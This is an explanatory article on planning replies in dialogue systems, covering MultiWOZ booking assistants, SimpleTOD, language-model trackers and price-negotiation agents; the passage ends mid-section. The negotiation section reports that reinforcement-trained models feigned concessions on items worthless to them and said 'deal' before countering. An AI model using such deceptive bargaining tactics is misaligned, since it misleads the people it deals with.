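# Planning a reply before writing it: control and debugging in neural dialogue systems

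## What it means to plan a reply before writing it

A dialogue system is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person, in text or speech. Some dialogue systems help with a task, such as booking a table or looking up a train, and others just chat. Designers have two broad ways of getting from the conversation so far to the next reply. In end-to-end generation, one trained model maps the conversation to the words of the reply, with no designed step in between. In a planned system, a component called the planner first chooses a plan, which is a short, explicit description of what the next reply should do. Another component, the generator, then turns the plan and the conversation into words. The plan may be a label such as "ask for the departure city", a price, a set of moves in a game, a sentence of knowledge or a paragraph of written reasoning. People can read and change the plan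 before the generator writes the reply.

Suppose a traveller asks a train-information service, "Is there a train to Leeds after six?", without naming her departure station. An end-to-end system answers, "Yes, the next one is at 18:15." That answer assumes a departure station, and a developer who wants to know why can examine only the conversation, the reply and the many numbers inside the model. If a system that plans its replies makes the same mistake, its log also contains the plan, inform(departure_time=18:15), so the developer can see that the system stated a time when it should have asked a question. She can replace the plan with request(departure_city) and rerun the generator, which then writes, "Which station will you be leaving from?" She can also add a rule that prevents the planner from stating a time until it knows the departure city. Labels such as inform and request, which name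 what an utterance does, are called dialogue acts.

### Pipelines and end-to-end models

The planned design is the older one for practical tasks. Early systems such as SUNDIAL, which gave out train and flight timetables, combined learned speech recognition with hand-written rules. Serban, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, describe the chain of components that became standard, also using a train timetable as the example. An interpreter labels the user's intent. A state tracker keeps a running estimate of the departure city, arrival city and departure time. A response selector, the planner in this chain, picks an action, such as giving a time or asking the user to repeat a city. A language generator then turns the action into a sentence, often by filling in a template. Each component can learn from examples, but each needs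 its own labelled set. Madotto (2021), in *Taming the Beast*, a doctoral thesis on controlling conversational models, remarks that this architecture had stayed substantially the same for three decades. Nakano, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems Engineering*, still call it widely used, alongside newer systems in which a large language model does everything.

In the mid-2010s neural networks offered a way to avoid the labelling. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a network to predict the next utterance from the previous ones, once on chats from an IT helpdesk and once on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, without labels for intents or slots. Serban and colleagues single out two properties of such systems: they need no labels for inner steps, and all their parameters are trained on one objective function, usually the probability of the human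 replies in the training data. Avoiding labels was attractive because, as *Attention with Intention for a Neural Network Conversation Model* (2015) points out, hand labels are expensive and prone to error. The approach appealed most for chitchat, where, according to *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a system rarely has to consult a database and can learn from very large open collections of talk. Vinyals and Le's model already showed a weakness of this approach. When asked what its job was, it answered that it was a lawyer, and when asked what it did, it answered that it was a doctor. The system had not recorded a choice of occupation that someone could look up and correct.

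### The plan as a variable

Write $x$ for the conversation so far, $z$ for the plan and $y$ for the reply. The probability that a planned system gives the reply $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The planner supplies $p(z \mid x)$, the probability of each plan given the conversation. The generator supplies $p(y \mid x, z)$, the probability of the reply given the conversation and the plan. The sum runs over every plan the planner might choose. In the train example, suppose the planner gives probability 0.7 to stating a time and 0.3 to asking for the departure city. Suppose also that the generator produces the question 90% of the time when the plan is to ask and 5% of the time when the plan is to state a time. The traveller then gets the question with probability 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.305.

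Working systems usually pick one plan and write from it instead of computing this sum. The sum would be easy with a dozen possible acts, but richer plans are too numerous to add up. *Semantic-Enhanced Explainable Finetuning for Open-Domain Dialogues* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a Chinese chat model that plans the emotion, dialogue act and topic words of each reply. The paper leaves perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, out of the model's ordinary results because there are too many possible plans to sum over.

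The factorisation describes a real design only if the system stores a particular $z$ and the generator reads it, since anyone can write an end-to-end model in the same form by inventing a $z$ and summing over it. When the system does store $z$, people can inspect, edit or override the plan. Inspecting the plan means reading the $z$ that the planner chose. Editing it means changing a part, such as the time in inform(departure_time=18:15), before the generator runs. Overriding it means replacing the planner's choice with a plan from a person or a rule. A rule can also act as a filter, giving forbidden plans a probability of zero and redistributing their probability among the others. Editing and overriding change the generator's input but not the generator itself. In the numerical example, overriding the plan with request(departure_city) raises the probability of the right question from 0.305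 to 0.9.

All of this depends on the generator using $z$. If it does not use $z$, then $p(y \mid x, z) = p(y \mid x)$ for every plan, the question appears with probability 0.305 whatever the plan, and the override has no effect. Ordinary logs might not reveal this, because the replies occur at the same rates as before and often agree with the logged plans. They agree because both derive from the same conversation. When a traveller names her station, for example, the planner chooses to state a time and the generator independently states one. Testing whether the plan affects the reply requires changing the plan and observing the reply.

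Generators can drift into this state during training. The training objective rewards accurate prediction of the human reply, and attention to $z$ improves the prediction only if $z$ adds information missing from $x$. The problem is best known from latent actions, which are plans whose values the model learns without human labels. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) explains that if a model can reconstruct the text without the latent variable, its objective pushes that variable towards carrying no information, an outcome known as posterior collapse. In dialogue, *DialogVED* (2022) attributes the problem to the generator's direct access to the conversation. One countermeasure, from *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017), is an additional training task in which the model must predict which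 words the reply will contain, regardless of order, so that the latent variable must carry information about the whole reply. Plans with human labels are less prone to this problem, since a label based on the human reply usually adds information. But if the plan is easy to guess from the conversation, training does little to make the generator use it.

Adherence, the share of replies that do what the plan says, is the obvious thing to measure. Zheng and colleagues gave their generator plans extracted from the human replies in the test set. Its replies contained about 92% of the planned topic words, compared with 4% for the same pretrained model without a plan. On F1, a score out of 100 that is lowered by both missing and spurious labels, it reached about 90 for dialogue acts and 70 for emotions, compared with 47 and 20 without a plan. The plans clearly steered the wording, but the emotion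 figure is harder to interpret because the classifier used to judge emotions was right only 64% of the time on its own test data. The plans also suited their conversations, since a person had in effect already carried them out. An override often calls for something that the conversation makes unlikely, so adherence may well be lower there.

### What reaches the reply without passing through the plan

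A generator that saw only $z$ would be easy to understand. Everything specific in the reply would have to come from the plan, and the plan would have to contain everything specific that the reply needs. Most generators see the conversation as well, and so information can reach the reply without passing through the plan. This is bypass. In the notation of information theory, where $I$ stands for the information that one quantity carries about another,

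$$I(y; x, z) = I(y; z) + I(y; x \mid z)$$

The left side is all the information that the generator's inputs provide about the reply. The first term on the right is the information provided by the plan. The second is what the conversation adds once the plan is known, and it measures the bypass. Giving the generator more input can in principle improve its replies, since it can ignore the extra input. But the plan does not account for whatever the generator takes directly from the conversation. A large first term also does not prove that the plan influenced the reply, since the two may agree only because both follow from the conversation.

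Wen, Vandyke and colleagues (2016), in *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System*, built an early system that deliberately combined the two routes. Their restaurant-search assistant keeps a belief state, a human-readable record of what the user wants, written as slots and values such as area=north. It also summarises the user's words as a vector of unlabelled numbers, and it uses both to produce the reply. The belief state required labels for an intermediate step, which a purely end-to-end system avoids, but the researchers found the belief state critical to completing the task.

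Bypass helps a system more when its intermediate record leaves out more. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compared 16 assistants on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar services. A simulated user pursued 1,000 goals with each assistant, and a conversation counted as a success if the user got all the requested information and an offer that met every constraint. In some assistants, the tracker recorded the user's constraints but lost the intent, such as the wish to confirm a booking time. One such assistant succeeded 27.8% of the time. When a joint model that also received the user's own words chose the actions and wording instead, success rose to 40.4%. The swap changed more than the generator's input, so bypass may not explain the whole gain, but the researchers attribute it to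 the intents that the model recovered from the user's words.

The best assistant of the 16 had no such route. Its generator looked up a human-written sentence that matched the dialogue act, and the assistant succeeded 80.9% of the time. So for booking, a detailed enough act can contain everything the reply needs. By contrast, *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) pairs coarse acts with a generator that reads the full history, on the grounds that negotiation is too open-ended for acts alone to be enough.

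### Control, explanation and repair

Controllability, explainability and debuggability are often promised together by people who argue for planning, but a system can have one without the others. A system is controllable if people can set its behaviour, explainable if its plan accounts for the reply, and debuggable if a developer can locate a fault and repair it.

A train assistant's generator might always ask a question or state a time when the plan says to, but choose the particular train directly from the conversation. The operator then has complete control over the dialogue act, but when the assistant names the wrong train, the plan can't explain the error because it didn't determine the choice of train. In another system, the planner might keep offering times for a line that has closed. The log shows the fault immediately, but if the system has no dialogue act for announcing a closure,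 editing the plan won't fix it. Someone has to add the act, label examples and retrain. When the plan is a written chain of reasoning, the problem of explanation is called faithfulness, the degree to which the text reflects what produced the reply.

Zheng and colleagues claim that their chat model offers both control and explanation, because people or rules can change its plans and a developer can trace an improper reply by checking the predicted plan. Their experiments support the claim about control, but they argue for error tracing without testing it. Since their generator reads the whole conversation as well as the plan, a developer who found a correct plan behind a bad reply still wouldn't know whether the generator had misused the plan or the history.

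*TicketTalk* (2020) proposes a single model for ticket transactions but acknowledges that separate modules are more transparent and "in some respects easier to debug". According to Madotto, a developer extends a modular system to a new domain by adding rules and functions, whereas a single model needs an expensive round of retraining on all the domains together.

Separate modules also let researchers replace one module and measure the effect. Takanobu and colleagues took their best assistant, left its understanding, tracking and planning alone, and replaced the sentence look-up with a neural generator. Success fell from 80.9% to 43.0%. Since everything else was held fixed, the loss must lie in the new generator or in how it fits with the rest. Nakano and colleagues regard the pipeline's modules as largely independent and therefore easy to replace, while the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for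 Dialogue Systems* (2019) warns that a change to one module forces changes in all the later ones, and that a score for the whole system does not show which module is responsible for it. The MultiWOZ comparison partly supports both views. The assistants still ran with replaced modules, and the researchers could measure the result, but a module's own score did not always predict that result. Of two state trackers, the one with the higher accuracy on single turns (48.6% against 46.7%) gave the worse assistant (22.4% success against 27.8%).

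### Replacing the predicted plan with the right one

When a planned system gives bad replies, a developer can use the oracle-plan test to find out whether the problem is in the planner or the generator. The test isolates the generator by replacing the predicted plan with an oracle plan, which is extracted from the human reference reply.

Suppose judges read 1,000 replies that a system wrote from its own predicted plans and find 700 of them (70%) acceptable. The developer then runs the same generator on the same conversations with oracle plans, and the judges accept 880 (88%). The oracle plans cut the failure rate from 30% to 12%, a reduction of three fifths, which suggests working on the planner before the generator. The remaining failures may come from clumsy writing, the generator's failure to follow the plan, or a plan format too coarse to express what the reply needed. The gain of 18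 percentage points is also a net figure, so the oracle plans may have made 200 replies acceptable and 20 others unacceptable.

Oracle plans leak information about the reference reply, which is a serious weakness of the test. Zheng and colleagues take an utterance's topic words from the utterance itself, so their oracle plan gives the generator words from the same reply that the metrics compare its output with. The GPT-2 version of their model scored 6.2 with predicted plans and 19.6 with oracle plans on BLEU-2, which measures overlap with the human reply in short word sequences. Part of that increase is nearly automatic. No planner could be expected to match the oracle score either, because a conversation usually allows many good topics and the planner cannot know which ones a particular person chose.

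So the gap between predicted and oracle plans is better treated as an upper limit on how much a better planner could improve replies. Coarse plans leak less about the reference reply than detailed ones, and leakage distorts human judgements of whether a reply is acceptable less than it distorts overlap scores. A developer could also ask people who have not seen the reference reply to write the plans. If acceptance in the invented case were then 82%, a better planner could plausibly gain 12 of the 18 points, and the other 6 would be in doubt.

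### How errors compound

Errors in planning and generation compound. If the plan is right 85% of the time and the generator follows it 93% of the time, the system carries out a right plan in 0.85 × 0.93, or about 79%, of its replies. If errors are independent across replies, the chance of doing this five times in a row is about 31%. These numbers are also invented, and the multiplication assumes that the generator follows right and wrong plans equally often. Bypass can break that assumption in a helpful way, because a generator that has the conversation as input may depart from a bad plan and write a good reply.

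Compounding errors were a main argument for end-to-end training from the start. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems*, objected that training modules one at a time leaves the whole system fragile when errors accumulate. *Crossing the Conversational Chasm* (2021) adds that later components inherit the mistakes of earlier ones and cannot send corrections back. *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2017) found that slot errors, such as a wrong city, hurt a system more than errors in recognising the user's intent.

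Large language models show the same pattern. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) studied chains of models working on reasoning and coding problems, not dialogue, and traced the vast majority of unrecoverable failures to a flawed plan in the first step. The rate of such flaws varied widely by task. As planner, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, introduced an error in 11% of the coding cases and 40% of the cases from AgiEval, the hardest benchmark for planners in the study.

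One approach is to keep the steps but train them together, so that each adapts to the others' errors. *Joint System-Wise Optimization for Pipeline Goal-Oriented Dialog System* (2021) reports that joint training raised success on MultiWOZ by 12% with simulated users and 16% with people, compared with strong existing pipelines. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) still presents joint training as the standard solution.

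Whether a planned system performs worse than an end-to-end one is an empirical question, because the end-to-end model has to make the same decisions internally, where its errors are harder to count. In Takanobu and colleagues' comparison of models from early 2020, the best pipeline scored 80.9% and the best end-to-end model 48.5%, though even that model predicted dialogue acts as an intermediate step.

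Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *clem:todd*, repeated the contest with language models in every role, on 117 booking tasks. With GPT-4o, a single model completed 81% of the bookings, a chain of modules in a fixed order completed 65%, and a chain in which another language model chose the next module completed 84%. The three-point difference is only three or four bookings, so the single model and the flexible chain performed about equally well. The fixed chain was clearly worse and took about twice as long per conversation as the single model. With the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, the fixed chain fell further behind, at 41% against 71%, partly because its modules did not have the full history of the conversation. Chalamalasetti and colleagues caution that the low scores may reflect the very simple pipeline they chose as much as the models inside it.

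## Booking assistants that track what the user wants

Researchers used MultiWOZ to train many of the booking assistants compared so far. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) presented about 10,000 written conversations between pairs of people, at least ten times as many as any earlier labelled collection of this kind. The conversations concern visits to Cambridge, and *Where is the context?* (2020) reports that they average about 14 turns. One crowd worker played a visitor with a set goal and another, known as the wizard, played the assistant. According to *MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020), after each message from the visitor, the wizard recorded the updated belief state, the software listed the matching database entries, and the wizard used the list to write a reply. A second round of labelling added the dialogue acts.

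Assistants trained on MultiWOZ mostly go through the same steps. In one of Takanobu and colleagues' tests, a simulated user had just booked a moderately priced restaurant and asked for a hotel with parking in the same price range. The best assistant added hotel-pricerange=moderate and hotel-parking=yes to its belief state, and a database search found 14 hotels. The system act would then be something like inform(choice=14) and recommend(name). The assistant told the user there were 14 options and proposed one. When the user asked for the postcode, the assistant gave it.

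Researchers usually score these steps separately. Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns at which every slot in the belief state matches the human labels, so one wrong slot out of about 30 makes the whole turn wrong. A tracker called TRADE got 96.9% of individual slots right but only 48.6% of whole states. The inform rate measures how often the assistant offers a hotel, train or other entry that fits the request. The success rate measures how often it supplies all the details the user asked for, such as a postcode.

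In the usual test, the model writes replies for conversations that people have already finished. The next turn always follows the human wizard's reply, even if the model's reply was bad. A model can therefore get a high success rate without completing a booking with a user.

### One model that writes every step

In *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020) turned the whole procedure into a single piece of text. Their system, SimpleTOD, is OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, trained further on MultiWOZ. Each training text contains the conversation so far, the belief state, a summary of the database search, the system acts and the reply, in that order and separated by special markers. When the system runs, the model writes the belief state and stops. An ordinary program searches the database and adds the number of matches to the text,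 and the model continues with the acts and the reply. The reply contains placeholders such as hotel_name, which another program fills in from the belief state and the database.

Write $b$ for the belief state, $d$ for the search result and $a$ for the acts, with $x$ and $y$ still standing for the conversation and the reply. Then

$$p(b, a, y \mid x) = p(b \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, b, d)\; p(y \mid x, b, d, a), \qquad d = \mathrm{search}(b)$$

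The plan $z$ now has two parts, $b$ and $a$, and the same network computes all three probabilities. It is trained only to predict each next piece of the text. SimpleTOD is therefore trained end to end, but a person can still read the belief state and the acts and overwrite either before the network generates the reply. The survey *End-to-end Task-oriented Dialogue* (2023) calls this type "modularly end-to-end" to distinguish it from systems with no intermediate steps.

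In one of SimpleTOD's test conversations, which resembles the train example at the start of the previous section, the user asked for a train to Ely on Sunday without naming a departure station. The human wizard had asked what time the user wanted to arrive, but SimpleTOD offered a train leaving Cambridge at 9:50. The belief state contained only the day and the destination, while the acts included stating the departure station and offering to book. A developer could see from this that the model had guessed the station. The user's next message showed that the guess was right, but the developer could still replace the acts with a request for the departure station and have the model rewrite the reply.

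SimpleTOD had a success rate of 70.1% on the usual test, compared with 60.4% for DAMD, the better of the two end-to-end models in Takanobu and colleagues' comparison. SimpleTOD's joint goal accuracy was 55.8%, but it fell to 16.8% when Hosseini-Asl and colleagues removed the markers that show who is speaking and where each segment ends.

### Repairing a wrong slot

Suppose a user asks SimpleTOD for a moderately priced hotel with parking, and the model writes "cheap" in the belief state. A developer notices the error and corrects the price slot. The table shows what would happen next, using invented hotels and numbers.

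| Step | With the wrong slot | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Belief state | hotel pricerange cheap, hotel parking yes | hotel pricerange moderate, hotel parking yes |
| Database search | 6 matches | 14 matches |
| System acts | inform choice, recommend name | inform choice, recommend name |
| Reply | "I have 6 cheap hotels with parking. How about Elm House?" | "I have 14 moderate hotels with parking. How about Mill Lodge?" |

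The acts and the sentence pattern are the same in both columns. The reply changes because the search returns different hotels and the program fills the placeholders with different values. Both steps are ordinary code, so the edit is sure to take effect. If the corrected search found no hotels, the model would have to switch from a recommendation to an apology, and its training can at best make that switch likely.

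The edit also lasts for only one turn. SimpleTOD writes each new belief state from the text of the conversation without reading the previous state, so it may write "cheap" again after the next message. *Improving Multi-turn Task Completion in Task-Oriented Dialog Systems via Prompt Chaining* (2025) describes a 2023 system, ZS-TOD, that replaces the conversation history with the previous state, so both corrections and uncorrected errors would carry forward.

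Hosseini-Asl and colleagues came closest to testing such repairs when they replaced the model's belief states with the labelled ones. The effect on success was inconsistent. In the version of SimpleTOD that did best on the usual test, success fell from 70.1% to 67.1%. In a version that received reference search results, it rose from 63.4% to 72.8%. One likely reason for the weak effect is that the model reads the whole conversation, so it can often write a suitable reply whatever the belief state contains. When the correct acts were supplied as well, success rose to 85.8% in the first version and 83.2% in the second. Part of that gain is automatic, because the labelled acts list the details that the human reply gave, and the success rate depends on including those details.

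The best-scoring version wrote its acts and replies without using the database search results. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues found that the labels and the database sometimes disagree, for instance over the name of a restaurant, which may be why using the results lowered the score. In real use, though, a model needs the number of matches to reliably tell the user when there are none.

Editing a slot cannot fix some faults. Takanobu and colleagues gave another of their assistants the same hotel goal. Its tracker recorded the parking but missed the price range, and the assistant answered the request with a booking reference number. When the user asked for the postcode, the assistant thanked the user for using the service. Adding the missing price range would have corrected the search but probably would not have produced the postcode, because this was one of the trackers that lost the user's intent,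 and the log did not record the postcode question.

### Sixteen assistants, tested whole

Takanobu and colleagues built their 16 assistants largely from interchangeable parts. Four were full pipelines, ten used a joint model for at least two neighbouring steps, and two were end-to-end models. The winning pipeline contained only one trained neural network, a version of BERT, Google's language model, which labelled the user's intents and slots. Hand-written rules updated the belief state and chose the acts, and the generator retrieved sentences written by people. When the researchers replaced the rules for choosing acts with a planner trained by reinforcement learning, the success rate with simulated users fell from 80.9% to 54.1%.

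They then tested five of the assistants on people, with 100 crowd workers for each.

| Assistant | Success with simulated users | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, hand-written tracking and planning, looked-up sentences | 80.9% | 62% |
| DAMD, end to end | 48.5% | 23% |
| BERT, hand-written tracking, joint planner and generator (LaRL) | 47.7% | 23% |
| Neural tracker (SUMBT), joint planner and generator (LaRL) | 40.4% | 14% |
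| Neural tracker (SUMBT), hand-written planning, looked-up sentences | 27.8% | 27% |

The same pipeline won by a wide margin with both simulated users and people, but the order below it changed. The assistant that came last of the five in simulation came second with people, although a four-point gap could easily be chance with 100 conversations each. The simulation may have favoured looked-up sentences, though that can't explain the winner's lead with people. The simulated user was itself built from MultiWOZ, so it probably interpreted MultiWOZ sentences more reliably than newly written ones.

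The pipeline also handled longer tasks better than DAMD. It succeeded on 87% of goals that involved one service, 78% of those with two and 69% of those with three, while DAMD's success rates were 65%, 34% and 12%. Takanobu and colleagues attribute the difference to the detailed labels at each step of the pipeline.

Scores for single modules were a poor guide to these results. The neural generator that did so badly in the winning pipeline had scored 51.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human wording, against 33.1 for the sentence look-up. BLEU rewards familiar phrasing, but a well-phrased sentence is no use to someone who needs an address if it leaves the address out. BLEU was just as misleading about the joint models. HDSA, which learned from labelled acts, scored 23.6 to LaRL's 12.8, yet with the same understanding and tracking modules, HDSA succeeded 34.3% of the time and LaRL 47.7%.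 LaRL plans with latent actions and was also trained by reinforcement learning.

The tests of single modules also supplied correct inputs at every turn, which a working assistant doesn't have. DAMD's success rate was 60.4% on finished human conversations, 48.5% with a simulated user, where its earlier mistakes carried over into later turns, and 23% with people. The success rate of TSCP, the other end-to-end model, fell from 45.3% on finished conversations to 11.8% with a simulated user. Takanobu and colleagues used code available by the end of February 2020, so the 16 systems they tested did not include SimpleTOD, whose published scores come from finished conversations.

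### Planning the sentences as well

A dialogue act specifies what a reply should contain but not how to phrase it. Given a restaurant's price, area, cuisine and rating, a generator could write one long sentence or several short ones. Reed, Oraby and Walker (2018) tested whether one more item in the plan could control such choices in *Can Neural Generators for Dialogue Learn Sentence Planning and Discourse Structuring?* Their generator read only the plan, so it could not bypass the plan by drawing on a conversation. A rule-based program wrote all the training text in the first two experiments and much of it overall, so the researchers knew exactly which choices each of its examples contained.

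In the first experiment the extra item was the number of sentences. After training on 64,442 examples, the generator produced the requested number in 99.5% of 398 tests. A generator without this item matched the number in the reference text only 22% of the time, but it was not given that number. A harder test took 31 restaurant descriptions and requested every possible number of sentences for each, 196 requests in all. The generator produced the requested number for 84% of them. It failed only when every attribute was supposed to get its own sentence, and it failed this way for all 31 descriptions. The training data contained few examples of that pattern, which matters because overrides often call for unusual plans.

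The second experiment tested merging, such as shortening the description of a restaurant whose price and rating are both low to "low rating and price". Reed and colleagues left every case where both were high out of the training data, then made 288 of the 408 tests exactly that case. A generator without an extra item never merged these correctly. With a simple yes-or-no item for merging, it did so 98% of the time. With an item that named the shared value (low, average or high), it managed only 9%, which surprised the researchers. The generator with the more detailed item was right in 36% of all 408 tests, or about 147. Only about 26 of those were high-value cases, so it must have got nearly all of the other 120 tests right. It probably failed on the high-value cases because it had never seen the value "high" in the merging item during training, whereas the yes-or-no item had no unseen values.

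In the third experiment, the extra item specified a contrast, such as cheap food but poor service. On 500 descriptions that allowed a contrast, the generator attempted one 422 times with the item and 13 times without it. Of the 422 attempts, 75% were correct. The scoring was all automatic, and Reed and colleagues left it to later work to assess whether the sentences read naturally.

### What the labels cost

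Reed and colleagues could generate their labels automatically, but belief states have to be labelled by people. If half of the turns in MultiWOZ belong to the visitor, the wizards recorded about 70,000 belief states while also holding a conversation, and the acts needed labels too.

The resulting labels were unreliable. The first major revision, MultiWOZ 2.1, corrected 32% of the belief-state labels across 40% of the turns, according to *MultiWOZ 2.4* (2021). *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (2021) lists the errors this revision addressed: values recorded a turn or more late, one value entered under several slots, values under the wrong slot, typos and forgotten values. Three more revisions followed within about two years. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (2020) traces the inconsistency to annotators interpreting the same conversations differently, which can happen even when they try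 to apply the same rules.

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues still found errors in version 2.1. One user asked for a restaurant table at 11:15, or at 10:15 if that was not available. The label gives 10:15, which no tracker could have worked out from the conversation up to that point. Another user mentioned wanting "multiple sports". SimpleTOD recorded this as a type of attraction, which counted as an error because the wizard had not recorded it. Correcting some of these labels raised SimpleTOD's joint goal accuracy from 55.8% to 57.5%. The best trackers of 2021 reached only about 60% on this version, and label errors account for an unknown part of the remaining 40%. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that noisy labels may also be why more accurate trackers did not always produce better assistants.

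The labels give a developer a state that she can inspect and correct, but a tracker trained on them also learns some of the annotators' inconsistencies, and a new service needs new labels. Mosharrof and Siddique (2024), in *Training Zero-Shot Generalizable End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog System*, aimed to remove the need for labels on individual turns, which take the most work to produce.

### Language models, with and without a belief state

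Large language models let developers keep the belief state and drop most of the labels. In *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, Hudeček and Dušek (2023) wrote instructions for five general-purpose models instead of training them on MultiWOZ. At each turn, the model first identified the service under discussion and then listed any slots that had changed. A program updated the belief state and searched the database, and the model wrote a reply from the conversation, the state and the search results. The state carries over from turn to turn, so a corrected slot would stay corrected until the model output a new value for it.

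The models were poor trackers. ChatGPT, the best of them, had a joint goal accuracy of 13% with instructions alone and 27% with two similar examples from MultiWOZ added, compared with 60% for specialised trackers. Replacing its belief states with the labelled ones raised success from 31% to 47% without examples and from 44% to 68% with them. The gain was larger and more consistent than SimpleTOD's, probably because a wrong state here also led to a wrong search, and the model based its reply on the results. Hudeček and Dušek suggest combining a language model with a specialised tracker.

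People got better results from ChatGPT than these figures suggest. In a small trial, 19 of 25 conversations succeeded (76%), with about one clarification or correction in each. A person who sees the wrong hotel can object, and the model can then correct the slot, which can't happen when the model is tested on a finished conversation.

In *Rethinking Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2024) removed the belief state. Their assistant, AutoTOD, gives a language model such as GPT-4 a description of the available services and lets it decide when to search or book and what to write to the user. It needs no training on labelled conversations. The paper criticises modular designs for, among other faults, their dependence on fully labelled data, the errors they accumulate and the effort needed to adapt them to new uses. Xu, Mao and colleagues report that AutoTOD completed tasks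 better than other systems, though in a simulation they designed themselves.

*AgentTOD* (2025) also objects to the fixed sequence of extracting the user's goals and then searching a database, because it is unnecessary when the user only says thank you and insufficient when a request needs several searches. Its assistant can call outside services several times in one turn. *DarwinTOD* (2026) presents such agents as the latest shift in the field, but its survey of them also includes ProTOD, a 2025 system that plans its conversations in two explicit stages.

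The evidence doesn't yet favour either design. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) states that large language models achieve state-of-the-art results with far less labelled data. This weakens the case for trained trackers but not for belief states, since a model can write a belief state from instructions. In the 2025 comparison by Chalamalasetti and colleagues, a single GPT-4o and a flexible chain of GPT-4o modules completed about the same share of bookings, so the extra structure made little difference there.

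An agent without a belief state still leaves some record of what the user wants. To search for a hotel, it has to send the database a request such as find_hotel(pricerange=moderate, parking=yes), which contains the same slots as a belief state. A developer can log that request, block it or change a value before the search runs. But the agent produces this record only when it makes a call. If a user mentions parking while asking about something else, a tracker would add it to the belief state at once, where a developer could check it. Without a tracker, the developer would have to wait until the next hotel search to see whether the model had taken parking into account.

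## Price negotiation with coarse dialogue acts

A booking assistant mostly finds out what the user wants and looks it up. A system that negotiates a price also has to decide what price to propose, which it can't look up in a database. Researchers can still train it on outcomes, because every negotiation ends either without a deal or with one whose value they can calculate.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained an end-to-end model in this way. Two players divided five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 of these conversations from crowd workers and trained a network to imitate them word by word, without labels for intents or offers. The network wrote fluent sentences but compromised too readily. They then trained it further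 with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores. It played against a fixed copy of the original network, which stood in for a human partner.

Training a model to maximise its score raised its average from 5.4 to 7.1 against a simulated partner. Against people, the average fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because fewer conversations ended in agreement (67.3%, down from 76.5%). Models trained or tuned this way tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The simulated partner usually gave in, but people often preferred to score zero. A model trained only to imitate people scored 5.2 against them, up from 4.7, when it drafted ten replies, simulated five endings to the conversation for each, and sent the reply with the best average result.

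When both models learned at once through reinforcement learning, their messages also drifted away from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore kept the partner fixed and added a round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. With these precautions, most of the new sentences were fluent, but some messages began with "deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Some models also asked for items worth nothing to them and later gave up those items as if making a concession. Nobody had designed this tactic, and the system had no plan in which a developer could have noticed or forbidden it.

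### From propose(150) to counter(245)

A year later, He He, Derek Chen, Anusha Balakrishnan and Percy Liang at Stanford applied reinforcement learning to dialogue acts instead of words. For *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, they collected CraigslistBargain, a dataset of 6,682 conversations in which crowd workers haggled over cars, bikes, flats and other items from real advertisements. Both sides saw the listing price, and the buyer also had a private target price.

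In one of these conversations, the seller lists a ten-year-old television at $275 and the buyer's target is $192. After asking about scratches, the buyer says that $275 is a little high and suggests $150. A system built to the Stanford design would answer as the seller in three steps.

First, a parser uses hand-written rules based on keywords and prices to turn the buyer's message into an act. The first price in a conversation counts as propose, and a new price after that counts as counter. A message that starts with a question word counts as inquire, and a message that follows a question counts as inform. Here the parser produces propose(150). The researchers labelled all the training conversations with the same rules, so they avoided the annotation costs of MultiWOZ.

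Next, the manager, which is this system's planner, predicts the seller's act. It uses the earlier acts $z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}$ and the details of the sale $c$, but none of the messages. The planner's probability is then $p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}, c)$, whereas an ordinary planner would use the whole conversation. The manager also converts prices to a scale that depends on its role. For a seller, 1 is the listing price and 0 is a bottom line set at 70% of it, which is $192.50 for the television. The buyer's $150 becomes −0.52. The human seller in this conversation countered with $245, or 0.64 on the scale, so we assume the manager also chooses counter(245).

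Last, the generator searches a database of human messages whose prices have been replaced by blanks. It keeps those that answered a proposal with a counter-offer and ranks them by how closely the message before each one resembles what the buyer just wrote. It then samples from the best matches and fills in the price. The reply might be "How about $245?"

The human seller offered to deliver the television free if the buyer lived nearby, and they settled on $225 with delivery. The acts for these turns, counter(245), counter(225) and agree, omit delivery, so the manager would treat $225 with delivery and $225 without it as the same offer. A retrieved sentence could also offer delivery that the manager never planned, and a developer who changed the price to $260 would not remove that offer. The researchers accepted that text could bypass the manager in this way because their acts leave out so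 much. The act inform, for instance, indicates that the generator should answer a question but does not contain the answer.

### Three ways to set the strategy

The simplest way to train the manager is to have it imitate people. It learns which act they usually choose next, so it bargains roughly like an average crowd worker.

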